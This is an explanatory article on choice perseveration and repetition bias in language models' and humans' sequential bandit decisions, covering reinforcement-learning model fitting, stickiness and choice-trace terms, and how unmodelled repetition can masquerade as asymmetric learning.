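# Choice perseveration and repetition bias in language models' sequential decisions

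## What does it mean to fit a learning model to a language model's choices?

Choice perseveration is a tendency to repeat an earlier choice regardless of its outcome. Psychologists and neuroscientists study it by having people or animals choose repeatedly among the same few options. Researchers now give the same tasks to language models, which also often settle on one option and keep choosing it. A model may repeat an option because it has produced good rewards, which is a form of learning. It may also repeat an option merely because it has picked that option before, and it can then stay with a poor option even as evidence against it accumulates.

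Most attempts to tell these cases apart borrow a method from psychology. The researcher writes down a learning model, which is a simple formula for how a learner makes choices, with a few adjustable numbers. The researcher then searches for the values of those numbers that make the language model's observed choices most probable, and takes those values as a description of the language model.

### The task, as text

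The usual task is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". The chooser faces several options, called arms, and has to learn from outcomes how likely each one is to pay out. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris, et al., 2024) points out that the chooser sees the payoff only of the arm it picked, so it learns nothing about an arm it never tries.

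A person in such an experiment presses buttons and remembers what happened. A language model gets a text, the prompt, which describes the game, lists every past trial and asks for the next choice. The language model answers with the name of an arm. A program then draws the payoff, adds one line to the record and sends the longer prompt back. Here is an invented example after three trials:

> You are playing two slot machines, F and J. Each play pays 1 point or nothing. The machines pay with different probabilities, which you do not know. Collect as many points as you can.
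>
> - Trial 1: you played machine F and won 1 point.
> - Trial 2: you played machine F and won nothing.
> - Trial 3: you played machine J and won 1 point.
>
> Which machine do you play in trial 4? Answer with one letter.

A language model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same between trials. Its only information about the particular game is in the context, the text it reads before it answers. Researchers call learning from this text in-context learning.

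Prompts vary between studies. In Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, the language model visits four imaginary casinos 24 times each, and the machines are labelled with random letters in random order. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, use two planets, X and Y, and limit the answer to a single token, which leaves no room for written reasoning. *TextBandit* (2025) reports outcomes only in words, as a token earned or not earned. Krishnamurthy and colleagues built 32 prompt designs from five two-way decisions, including whether the language model may reason before answering and whether it sees the raw list of trials or a summary with the number of plays and average payoff of each arm. The summary removes any pull towards the latest choice because it hides which arm came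 last, but the number of plays still shows which arm the language model has picked most.

Experimenters also set the sampling temperature, which controls how random the language model's answers are. At temperature 0, the language model always gives its most probable answer, and the remaining randomness comes from the payoffs.

### The learning model

The learning model that researchers fit most often to such records has two parts, a rule for learning and a rule for choosing. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, a standard guide to the method, set out both. The first is the Rescorla-Wagner model. It keeps one number for each arm, the arm's value, and after each trial it moves the value of the chosen arm towards the payoff:

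$$Q_{t+1}(k) = Q_t(k) + \alpha\,(r_t - Q_t(k))$$

Here $Q_t(k)$ is the value of arm $k$ on trial $t$, and $r_t$ is the payoff. The difference in brackets is the prediction error, which is how much better or worse the payoff was than the value. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error added to the chosen arm's value. The values of the other arms don't change.

The second part is the softmax rule, which turns values into probabilities of choice:

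$$p_t(k) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,Q_t(k))}{\sum_i \exp(\beta\,Q_t(i))}$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strictly choices follow the values. At $\beta = 0$ the learner chooses at random, and at very high $\beta$ it almost always takes the arm with the highest value. $\beta$ is a parameter of the fitted learner and is separate from the sampling temperature that an experimenter sets on the language model.

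Take the invented record, with $\alpha = 0.3$, $\beta = 3$ and both values starting at 0. On trial 1 the values are equal, so each machine has a probability of 0.50. Machine F pays 1. The prediction error is 1 − 0 = 1, and the value of F rises to 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. On trial 2 the probability of choosing F is therefore exp(0.9) / (exp(0.9) + 1), which is 0.71. This time F pays nothing. The error is 0 − 0.30 = −0.30, and the value falls to 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21. The whole run looks like this:

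| Trial | Value of F before the choice | Value of J before the choice | Probability of F | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | F | 1 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.71 | F | 0 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.65 | J | 1 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.43 | | |

F remains the more probable choice on trial 3, right after a loss, because the learner has a small positive value for F and none yet for J. The learner has no separate tendency to repeat choices.

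### What the fitting does

The table used settings picked by hand. In fitting, the choices are known and the researcher looks for the settings. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 3$, the probability that the learner makes exactly the three recorded choices, called the likelihood, is 0.50 × 0.71 × 0.35, or about 0.12. Increasing the learning rate to 0.9 raises the likelihood to 0.20, because a fast learner gives up nearly all of its value for F after one loss, which makes the switch to J more probable. Maximum-likelihood fitting searches for the settings that make the likelihood as large as possible. Programs add up the logarithms of the probabilities, since a product of hundreds of fractions soon becomes too small for a computer to hold.

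Three choices are far too few for a reliable fit. Choosing at random on every trial gives this record a likelihood of 0.125, slightly higher than the settings in the table do, and the best fit is at the edge of the allowed range, with a learning rate of 1 and an inverse temperature that grows without limit. Wilson and Collins say that an estimate at such a boundary is often, though not always, a sign of a problem. Longer records help, but only up to a point. Wilson and Collins simulated this learner for 1,000 trials with known settings and then fitted it to its own choices. The estimates were fairly close to the true values when the inverse temperature was between about 1 and 10, and worse outside that range. At the upper end, this is because choices already follow the values almost without exception, so raising the inverse temperature further hardly changes them.

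The search for the best-fitting parameters can also go wrong. Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) show in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* that the fitting problem is not convex for a close relative of this learner, in which the values of unchosen arms also fade. A program that only moves to better-fitting parameters may therefore stop before it finds the best ones, so researchers usually start it from many different points. Some studies of language models use variants of the method. Schubert and colleagues combine the likelihood with prior assumptions about plausible parameter values, and Wang and colleagues fit all the runs of a condition together, so that each run's estimate also draws on data from the others.

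Researchers commonly choose between learning models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), $k \ln T - 2 \ln \hat{L}$, where $k$ is the number of adjustable settings, $T$ the number of trials and $\hat{L}$ the best likelihood. They prefer the model with the lowest score, so each extra setting must improve the fit enough to offset the $\ln T$ it adds.

A comparison ranks only the learning models included in it, and a good rank does not guarantee that the winner behaves like the chooser. Wilson and Collins recount a demonstration by Palminteri and colleagues, who generated choices with a reward learner in a task where the good and bad options trade places. They then fitted two models to those choices. One repeats after a win and switches after a loss, while the other repeats earlier choices regardless of reward. The second fitted better, because a reward learner's choices come in long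 runs and a model that predicts repetition fits them well. But when simulated on the task, the repeat-only model could not switch after the good option changed. Wilson and Collins therefore advise researchers to simulate the fitted model and check that it reproduces the behaviour. Fitted settings need similar caution. A learning rate of 0.3 summarizes how choices varied with the record, but does not show that the language model stores or updates values internally.

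### Four reasons to repeat

Researchers also compute simpler figures that need no fitting. The win-stay rate is how often the chooser repeats its choice after a good outcome, and the lose-shift rate is how often it switches after a bad one. Some papers, such as Wang and colleagues', instead report how often the chooser switches after a win and after a loss. The invented record has one win followed by a repeat and one loss followed by a switch, so its win-stay and lose-shift rates are both 100%.

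Real people repeat their choices more than that. In *Anterior insular cortex glutamate-glutamine (Glx) levels predict general psychopathology*, 52 people played two-armed bandits. When they played for gains, they stayed with their choice after 84.5% of wins and 79.3% of losses, a lose-shift rate of about 21%. The outcome had a small effect compared with their general tendency to stay. At least four kinds of chooser could produce figures like these.

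A chooser may repeat an option because it has paid. A greedy chooser always picks the arm with the best average payoff so far, so it can stay with an arm after a loss. An arm that paid 8 times in 10 plays still averages 0.73 after an eleventh play that pays nothing, and a greedy chooser will pick it again if the other arm averages 0.50. This repetition is entirely due to reward. It can still be a mistake because, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues note, a greedy chooser that starts by trying each arm once may never return to the best one, however long it plays.

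Another agent repeats a choice because it made that choice before, which is choice perseveration in the strict sense. It would still tend to repeat the choice if the payoffs were swapped or removed.

A chooser may also have a label bias, a fixed preference for an option because of its name or its position in the prompt, which does not depend on past choices or outcomes. Wang and colleagues found that their language models almost always chose planet X first, before there was any outcome to learn from. Random letters and random order, as in the casinos of Schubert and colleagues, keep such a bias from favouring the same machine in every run, though within a run the model still prefers the same letter. Ignoring the bias can also distort the fit. In simulations by Wilson and Collins where the learner preferred one side, estimates of the learning rate and the inverse temperature improved greatly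 once the fitted model had a parameter for that preference.

Finally, the values may change slowly. Suppose one arm has a value of 0.7 and the other 0.2, and the better arm stops giving rewards. With a learning rate of 0.5, two losses in a row bring its value below the other's. With a learning rate of 0.05, it takes 25. A slow learner with a high inverse temperature will keep choosing that arm through most of those losses, and an observer who sees only the choices may well call it stubborn.

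All four give a high repeat rate, which is the central difficulty in this subject. They can also combine. For example, a label bias can decide the first choice, a lucky payoff can raise that arm's value, and slow updating or perseveration can keep the chooser there. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, makes the general point that a repeated choice can reflect expected reward, a tendency to repeat regardless of outcome, or both. The Rescorla-Wagner model with softmax has one parameter for how fast values change and another for how strictly choices follow them, but none for a direct effect of the label or the past choice.

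### The law of effect and the law of exercise

Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, distinguished the effects of outcomes and repetition in two laws of learning. By the law of effect, an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in a situation if satisfaction follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. By the law of exercise, a response becomes more firmly tied to a situation the more often the animal has made it there. Thorndike stated each law on the condition that other things were equal, including the factor described by the other law. He also noted that a slightly satisfying response made often may become more firmly established than a more satisfying one made rarely.

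Thorndike later lost much of his faith in the second law, the law of exercise. *After the Puzzle Boxes* (Hearst, 1999) describes work he resumed around 1930, in which he asked blindfolded people to draw four-inch lines hundreds of times without telling them how they did. The law of exercise would presumably predict that the lengths they drew most often at the start would become more frequent, but they did not. When Thorndike told people the actual length after each trial, they improved. He admitted, "I was wrong," and concluded that mere repetition plays a minor part.

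Recent work has been more favorable to the law of exercise. In *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, Lebedeva, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained ten mice to turn a wheel left or right for rewards whose odds switched occasionally. The mice earned a reward on 62% of trials, compared with 77% for an ideal observer, and their past choices predicted their next choice better than past rewards did. Lebedeva and colleagues then fitted 13 models to the choices, and the best five all included some form of perseveration. The simplest of the five adds up a term for reward, a term for past choices and a fixed bias toward one side. In its maximum-likelihood fits, the term for past choices had more than three times the weight of the term for reward.

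## How is a tendency to repeat written into a choice model?

The simplest of the best models that Lebedeva and colleagues fitted to their mice's choices adds a term for past choices to a term for reward. The past-choice term can be a bonus for repeating the latest choice or a running average of many choices. Either way, the model keeps its Rescorla-Wagner values. A third approach, win-stay/lose-shift, drops those values and depends only on whether the last choice won or lost.

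### A bonus for the last choice

The repetition term, also called stickiness, adds a constant $\kappa$ to the score of whichever option the chooser took on the previous trial:

$$p_t(k) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,Q_t(k) + \kappa\,c_{t-1}(k))}{\sum_i \exp(\beta\,Q_t(i) + \kappa\,c_{t-1}(i))}$$

Here $c_{t-1}(k)$ is 1 if the chooser picked option $k$ on the last trial and 0 otherwise. The new term does not depend on the payoff, so the chosen option gets the same bonus after a loss as after a win.

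With two arms of equal value, a repetition bonus of $\kappa$ gives a repeat probability of $1/(1+\exp(-\kappa))$, which is 0.73 at $\kappa = 1$ and 0.90 at $\kappa = 2.2$. A negative $\kappa$ produces alternation, a tendency to leave the last option regardless of its reward. At $\kappa = -1$, the chooser repeats with probability 0.27. The same $\kappa$ gives different repeat rates in different tasks. With four arms of equal value, $\kappa = 1$ gives a repeat probability of 0.48, compared with 0.25 by chance.

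With $\beta = 3$, a bonus of 1 for repeating the last choice cancels a one-third lead in value for the other option. In the invented record of machines F and J, the plain learner chose J on trial 4 with probability 0.57. J was also the last choice, so a bonus of 1 raises this probability to 0.78. The same bonus lowers the likelihood of the three recorded choices from 0.12 to 0.07, because they include a switch. A bonus of −1 would raise it to 0.14 instead.

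A repetition bonus has the largest effect when the options' values are close. A bonus of 1 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises 0.95 only to 0.98. *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis* makes this point about biases in general, and adds that repetition and alternation tend to be most robust when evidence is uncertain and the task is difficult. In its experiment, the people who learned best still had some bias, but less than the others.

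The repetition term depends only on the previous choice. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues had 862 people choose among four options whose payoffs drifted, and compared many hand-written learning models of their choices. The best model had six free parameters, one of them a bonus for the last action that could be positive or negative. It correctly predicted 60.6% of the choices of people whose data had not been used in the fitting. A recurrent neural network, which can carry any summary of the past forward, predicted 68.3%. Eckstein and colleagues then replaced the best hand-written model's formulas with small neural networks given only the same inputs, and accuracy rose only to 60.8%. The shortfall therefore seems to come from how little of the past the hand-written model keeps.

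### A choice trace

A choice trace, or choice kernel, extends the memory for choices. It keeps a number $C(k)$ for each option, which usually starts at 0. After every trial the number moves towards 1 for the option the chooser took and towards 0 for the others:

$$C_{t+1}(k) = C_t(k) + \tau\,(c_t(k) - C_t(k))$$

The rate $\tau$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old choices fade from the trace. The update has the same form as the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with the choice in place of the payoff. The trace enters the score with its own weight $\phi$, so option $k$ scores $\beta\,Q(k) + \phi\,C(k)$.

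This example has two arms of equal value, a rate of 0.3 and a weight of 2. The table compares a chooser who picks F three times and then J twice with one who has a one-step bonus of 1.

| Choices so far | Trace of F | Trace of J | Probability of F next, choice trace | Probability of F next, one-step bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.30 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| F F | 0.51 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| F F F | 0.66 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
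| F F F J | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| F F F J J | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

The trace builds up over a run of the same choice and persists after a single different one. The probability of repeating cannot exceed 0.88 here, because the trace never passes 1. At a rate of 1, the trace depends only on the last choice and is the same as the repetition term. With a negative weight, the chooser becomes more likely to switch after each repeat, so after three choices of F it would pick F again with probability 0.21.

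The rate and the weight can be hard to tell apart because after a single choice only their product matters. A rate of 0.3 with a weight of 2 predicts the same next choice as a rate of 1 with a weight of 0.6. The predictions of these two settings differ only over longer runs and after switches.

Sugawara and Katahira (2022), in *Choice perseverance underlies pursuing a hard-to-get target in an avatar choice task*, used the choice trace to explain why some people pursue an option that rarely rewards them. Their 148 participants repeatedly chose between two cartoon characters and tried to make the characters like them. In one pair, whichever character a person chose first became "hard to get" and reacted well only 10% of the time afterwards, while the other reacted well 50% of the time. Some people, the pursuers, still chose the hard-to-get character on more than half of the trials. In simulations,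 a higher weight on the choice trace produced this pursuit, and the fitted weights were higher among the pursuers. The grouping is loose, because someone choosing at random would also pick that character on more than half of the trials almost half of the time. The same choices also determined both the groups and the fitted weights. The attractiveness ratings are separate evidence, and only the pursuers came to rate the hard-to-get character as more attractive over the task.

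### Win-stay/lose-shift as a model

The win-stay and lose-shift rates are summaries of behaviour, but a modeller can turn them into a rule that generates choices. In *Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning Explains Human Choice Patterns in Decision-making Under Risk*, the rule has two free probabilities:

$$P(\text{repeat}) = \begin{cases} p(\text{stay}\mid\text{win}) & \text{after a win} \\ 1 - p(\text{shift}\mid\text{loss}) & \text{after a loss} \end{cases}$$

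*Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus*, a study of mice, uses a version with one free parameter, $\varepsilon$. The mouse follows the rule with probability $1 - \varepsilon/2$ after both wins and losses, and otherwise does the opposite. At $\varepsilon = 0$ it always follows the rule, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ it chooses at random.

The choice of version matters for repetition. The 52 people described earlier, who played for gains, stayed after 84.5% of wins and 79.3% of losses. The version with two probabilities reproduces both rates exactly. The version with one setting assumes that people switch after losses as reliably as they stay after wins. If wins and losses were equally common, these people followed the rule on about 53% of trials, so the best fit is an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.95, which would make people who repeated four choices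 in five look almost random.

The two probabilities also contain a repetition bonus. On $\kappa$'s logarithmic scale, the tendency to stay was 1.70 after a win and 1.34 after a loss. This is the same as a general bonus for staying of 1.52, plus 0.18 after a win and minus 0.18 after a loss. The 1.52 doesn't measure perseveration alone, because the rule ignores earlier payoffs, which can also keep people with an option after a loss.

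### From animal experiments to a formula

Before fitting any particular rule, a researcher can estimate from the data how far back choices matter. In *Dynamic Response-by-Response Models of Matching Behavior in Rhesus Monkeys*, Lau and Glimcher (2005) studied two monkeys over blocks of trials that differed in the relative frequency or size of rewards, with no signal when the block changed. They predicted each choice from past rewards and past choices. Recent rewards counted for more than older ones. The monkeys' own past choices also mattered, which Lau and Glimcher found perhaps surprising. Lau and Glimcher needed both kinds of history to reproduce the monkeys' settled preferences, their adjustment to a new block and the pattern of single responses.

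*Neural Signals Related to Outcome Evaluation Are Stronger in CA1 than CA3*, which credits Lau and Glimcher for the method, gives a version for animals that choose between a left and a right goal:

$$\log\frac{p_L(t)}{p_R(t)} = \sum_{j=1}^{10} a_j\,[R_L(t-j) - R_R(t-j)] + \sum_{j=1}^{10} b_j\,[c_L(t-j) - c_R(t-j)] + b_0$$

$R_L(t-j)$ is 1 if the animal went left $j$ trials ago and got a reward, and $c_L(t-j)$ is 1 if it went left on that trial, rewarded or not. The coefficients $a_j$ measure the influence of past rewards, the coefficients $b_j$ measure the influence of past choices, and $b_0$ measures a fixed preference for one side.

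The repetition term and the choice trace are restricted versions of the second sum. In the repetition term, $b_1 = \kappa$ and the other nine coefficients are zero. In the choice trace, $b_j = \phi\,\tau(1-\tau)^{j-1}$, so a rate of $\tau = 0.3$ and a weight of $\phi = 2$ give 0.60, 0.42, 0.29 and so on. The trace replaces ten coefficients with two parameters, but it assumes that a choice's influence fades steadily and never changes sign. A chooser that avoids its last option but returns to the one it used most over the past ten trials would violate that assumption.

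Modellers usually let the weight on past choices be positive or negative, because some experiments find repetition and others find alternation. In several early experiments, monkeys and rodents returned to options that had been rewarded, but otherwise tended to switch away from their last response. In *Global reward state affects learning and activity in raphe nucleus*, four macaques repeated their most recent choices regardless of reward. In *Individuals with problem gambling and obsessive-compulsive disorder learn through distinct reinforcement mechanisms*, people's past choices also had a positive effect on their next choices, both when they played for rewards and when they played to avoid losses.

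### Repetition as a way to save memory

A formula for repetition does not explain why a chooser would repeat an option for no reward. Gershman (2020), in *Origin of perseveration in the trade-off between reward and complexity*, derived a repetition term from a limit on memory. The theory concerns a policy $\pi(a|s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, where the state is the information the chooser needs to predict reward. Its central quantity is policy complexity:

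$$I = \sum_s P(s) \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{P(a)}$$

$P(s)$ is how often each state occurs, and $P(a)$ is how often the chooser takes action $a$ across all states. Complexity measures how much the chooser's actions depend on the state. If the chooser behaves the same way in every state, every ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the complexity is 0. A chooser that responds differently in every state has to remember more.

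Suppose now that the chooser wants as much reward as possible but cannot exceed some level of complexity. This amounts to maximizing $\beta$ times the average reward minus the complexity, where a tighter limit means a smaller $\beta$. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another within a state gains nothing. That requires $\beta\,Q(s,a) - \log[\pi(a|s)/P(a)]$ to be the same for every action in the state. Rearranging gives the choice rule that Gershman and Lai (2021), in *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia*, also use:

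$$\pi(a|s) \propto \exp[\beta\,Q(s,a) + \log P(a)]$$

This is the softmax rule with a bonus equal to the logarithm of the action's overall frequency. If a chooser takes one action 80% of the time and another 20%, and the two have equal value in the current state, it picks the common action with probability 0.8. With $\beta = 3$, the rare action's value must be 0.46 higher for the two to be equally likely. The common action works as a default, and departing from it uses up some of the limited complexity. Repeating the default reduces what the chooser has to store, but Gershman doubts that it saves computation, since looking up a stored habit takes about as much work as looking up a stored reward.

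The derivation does not carry over directly to a simple bandit with fixed payoffs. With only one state, the policy cannot vary between states, so its complexity is already zero. The theory is more relevant when the best arm changes, because the state then includes which arm is currently good, and tracking those changes takes memory.

The theory predicts a weight of 1 on $\log P(a)$. Gershman estimated $P(a)$ from each person's last five choices, which makes it similar to the choice trace. He then fitted the weight to two datasets. In one, 91 people learned which of several actions went with each of three or six pictures. In the other, 1,000 people played an online game that required switching between two tasks. The weight lay between 0.5 and 1.5 for 89% of the first group and 96% of the second, and a model with the weight fixed at 1 outperformed one that estimated it for each person. The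 theory fit people with low policy complexity less well, since they earned less than the theoretical maximum for their level of complexity.

Later work weakens the case somewhat. Gershman and Lai used a model that learns action frequencies gradually, and fitted it to data from 49 people with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder and 36 healthy people in a similar picture task. For most of them, the learning rate for the frequencies was close to zero. The frequencies then stay nearly equal, so the logarithms cancel and the repetition term has almost no effect. Support for the term may thus depend on how the modeller estimates an action's frequency. *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* found that people with less complex policies leaned more towards frequent but poor actions, as the theory predicts, but the correlation was small (r = −0.18).

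### When would evolution select a choice trace?

Repetition could also persist because it earns more reward. *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri, 2024) compares a choice trace with a positivity bias, either of which can make a chooser repeat itself. A positivity bias is a higher learning rate for better-than-expected outcomes than for worse-than-expected ones.

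Each simulated agent inherited five parameters: two learning rates, an inverse temperature, and the rate and weight of a choice trace. In each generation, a thousand agents played a two-armed bandit for 160 trials. The 5% who chose the better arm least often left no descendants, and the top 5% left two each. After 200 generations, Hoxha and colleagues checked whether the average agent had a positive trace weight and a positivity bias. They repeated the process 100 times for each environment. The environments in the first four rows below differ only in their reward probabilities. In the other rows, the agents either met a new pair of arms every 80 or 5 trials or kept the same pair while the better and worse arms switched.

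| Environment | Runs ending with a positive trace weight | Runs ending with a positivity bias |
|---|---|---|
| Arms pay 95% and 5% | 84% | 100% |
| Arms pay 75% and 25% | 36–52% | 100% |
| Arms pay 55% and 45% | 0% | 100% |
| Rich: arms pay 95% and 45% | 80% | 36% |
| New pair of arms every 80 trials | 100% | 100% |
| New pair of arms every 5 trials | 36% | 100% |
| One reversal | 0% | 84–100% |
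| 7 reversals | 0% | 52–96% |
| 31 reversals | 0% | 0% |

According to Hoxha and colleagues, a positivity bias helps because it exaggerates the difference between the good arm and the bad one, so a few unlucky payoffs have less effect. A choice trace can also protect against bad luck, but only after the agent has found the better arm. Before that, it keeps the agent on whichever arm it happened to try. This fits the table, where the trace does best when the arms are easy to tell apart or the agent has 80 trials to use what it has found.

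The result also depended on the agents' starting values. With payoffs of 75% and 25%, agents that began with all five numbers at zero evolved a positive trace weight in every run. Agents that began with a positivity bias and no trace never did, and their trace weight became slightly negative.

When the arms swapped reward probabilities, selection always favoured alternation. Hoxha and colleagues suggest that a growing urge to switch lets agents anticipate the next reversal. Their averages partly support this. With seven reversals at fixed intervals, the trace weight fell to −17, near the lowest value allowed (−20). When reversals could come at any trial, with the same number on average, it fell only to −4.4. Some alternation was therefore useful even when reversals did not follow a fixed schedule.

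### Could the term merely absorb noise?

If adding a repetition term improves a model's fit, that does not prove that the chooser perseverates. The term never worsens the fit to the data the model is fitted to, because setting its weight to zero gives back the original model. In *An Examination of Perseveration Terms in Reinforcement Learning Models*, Worthy, Cornwall and Don (2019) tested whether such terms make models too flexible. They simulated choices from two learners with no tendency to repeat, a basic prediction-error learner and a variant with decaying values. In half of the simulated data sets, they added random noise to the values on every trial. They then fitted both models to all the data, with and without a perseveration term.

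A perseveration term improved the fit even though no simulated learner perseverated, and it helped most when the values were noisy. Worthy and colleagues recovered the true settings less accurately with the extended models. They suggest that simpler models may be more useful for predicting behaviour in new environments and for developing theory.

The result is a strong objection to studies whose only evidence for perseveration is that adding a term for it improved the fit. It has less force against models that predict people outside the fitted data, as Eckstein and colleagues' winning model did, although their 60.6% is for the whole model and doesn't show how much the repetition term adds. Good recovery is also possible. Gershman simulated players of the task-switching game with known weights and recovered those weights well (r = 0.94), but the real players had made a median of 2,735 choices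 each. A few dozen trials provide much less data for estimating the weights.

Worthy and colleagues' design can also serve as a control. A researcher can fit a learner without a repetition term to the real choices, simulate new choices from it, and fit the extended model to those. The fitted repetition weights show how large the term can get without any perseveration. The weight from the real choices has to exceed them to count as evidence of perseveration.

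## How can repetition look like learning when the model has no term for it?

Worthy and colleagues showed that a repetition term can absorb noise when the chooser has no tendency to repeat. Leaving the term out causes a different error when the chooser does tend to repeat. Fitting still adjusts the model to make the recorded repeats probable, but without a term for past choices it can do so only through the effects of reward. This error is clearest when the chooser learns nothing.

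### One win and one loss

Suppose a chooser plays a two-armed bandit and repeats its last choice with probability 0.9, whatever the outcome. A researcher who doesn't know this fits a learning model with asymmetric learning rates, $\alpha^+$ for better-than-expected outcomes and $\alpha^-$ for worse-than-expected ones. The researcher codes a win as +1 and a loss as −1, and starts the values of both arms at 0.

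The chooser picks machine F and wins. The prediction error is 1, so the value of F becomes $\alpha^+$ while the value of J stays at 0. The fitted learner then repeats with probability

$$P(\text{repeat}\mid\text{first win}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta\,\alpha^+)}$$

This equals 0.9 when $\beta\,\alpha^+ = \ln 9$, or about 2.2. Any inverse temperature $\beta$ and gain learning rate $\alpha^+$ with that product give the same value, such as 4.4 and 0.5.

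If the chooser loses instead, the prediction error is −1 and the value of F becomes $-\alpha^-$:

$$P(\text{repeat}\mid\text{first loss}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(\beta\,\alpha^-)}$$

Neither $\beta$ nor $\alpha^-$ can be negative, so the model's probability of repeating a choice after a first loss cannot exceed 0.5, which it reaches at $\alpha^- = 0$. The chooser repeats nine times in ten, so most first losses push the loss learning rate towards zero. The fit ends with a positive learning rate for gains and none for losses. The chooser ignores both gains and losses, but the fit makes it look as if it learns from gains and ignores only losses.

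A model comparison would support the mistake. Suppose there are 100 such games, each with one outcome and one further choice, and half the outcomes are wins. With a single learning rate, any increase in the probability of repeating after a win brings an equal decrease after a loss. The best fit is therefore no learning at all, with a log-likelihood of −69.3 for the 100 second choices. Separate learning rates for wins and losses give a repeat probability of 0.9 after wins and 0.5 after losses, and a log-likelihood of about −50.9. The asymmetric learner's Bayesian information criterion is better by 32 points. A learner with one learning rate and a repetition term would improve on that by another 37 points, but the researcher would see this only by including it in the comparison.

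### A low learning rate with a high inverse temperature

Many studies code a win as 1 and a loss as 0, with values starting at 0. A first loss then produces no prediction error, because 0 − 0 = 0. The model repeats with probability 0.5 whatever its learning rate, so the trial carries no information about $\alpha^-$. Choosing a coding amounts to choosing a starting expectation, because a learner with outcomes of +1 and −1 and values starting at 0 makes the same predictions as one with outcomes of 1 and 0, values starting at 0.5 and twice the inverse temperature.

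A loss after a win can still lower the loss learning rate in this coding. But repetition can also look like learning in a model with only one learning rate. The table follows a chooser that stays with one arm through five wins and then five losses, while the value of the other arm remains at 0. It compares two fitted learners with the real chooser, which repeats its choice with probability 0.9 on every trial.

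| Outcomes so far | Slow learner: rate 0.2, inverse temperature 5 | Fast learner: rate 0.7, inverse temperature 3.5 | Real chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 win | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 5 wins | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 5 wins, 1 loss | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 5 wins, 2 losses | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| 5 wins, 5 losses | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Five wins bring the slow learner's value to 0.67, which, with a multiplier of 5, gives a repeat probability of 0.97. Five losses then reduce the value to 0.22, which still gives a repeat probability of 0.75. The slow learner's repeat probability averages 0.87 across all ten choices, so it is hard to tell from the real chooser in a short record. The fast learner can be told from the real chooser after one or two losses.

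A researcher who obtained the slow learner's parameters would probably conclude that the chooser averages over many outcomes and then exploits what it has found. In this case it does neither. The same parameters would be correct for a chooser that really does learn slowly, so the researcher cannot tell the two apart from the parameters alone.

### Feedback on both arms

Some experiments reveal the payoff of both arms after every choice. The learner then updates two values, and the researcher can fit four learning rates for gains and losses: $\alpha_c^+$ and $\alpha_c^-$ on the chosen arm, and $\alpha_u^+$ and $\alpha_u^-$ on the unchosen arm. A learner with confirmation bias learns more from outcomes that support its choice, which are gains on the chosen arm and losses on the unchosen arm.

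The same chooser, which repeats with probability 0.9 and uses no payoff, produces this pattern too. Outcomes are again +1 and −1, and values start at 0. After the first trial, the chosen arm's lead in value depends on the two outcomes:

| Chosen arm | Other arm | Lead of the chosen arm | Repeat probability in the best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Loss | $\alpha_c^+ + \alpha_u^-$ | 0.96 |
| Win | Win | $\alpha_c^+ - \alpha_u^+$ | 0.84 |
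| Loss | Loss | $\alpha_u^- - \alpha_c^-$ | 0.84 |
| Loss | Win | $-\alpha_c^- - \alpha_u^+$ | 0.50 |

The rates $\alpha_c^-$ and $\alpha_u^+$ only lower the lead, so the fit sets both to zero. If the four cases are equally common, $\beta\,\alpha_c^+$ and $\beta\,\alpha_u^-$ are both about 1.6 in the best fit. The fitted learner therefore learns only from outcomes that confirm its choice.

### Longer games

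These calculations cover only the first few choices, and the imitation gets worse as a game goes on. Suppose the asymmetric learner has a gain learning rate of 1, a loss learning rate of 0 and an inverse temperature of 2.2. Machine F wins, and its value becomes 1. Later the chooser switches to J, which also wins, and its value becomes 1 too. From then on neither value can change, because wins produce no prediction error and the loss learning rate is 0. The model predicts a repeat with probability 0.5 for the rest of the game, while the real chooser still repeats with probability 0.9. A fit to a long record has to balance early and late choices, so the size of the false gap between the learning rates depends on the payoffs and on how many trials each pair of arms gets.

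Repetition also looks like asymmetric learning only when there are good outcomes for a learner to overweight. The hard-to-get character in Sugawara and Katahira's avatar study offered few, so they expected perseveration to explain the pursuit of that character better than asymmetric learning.

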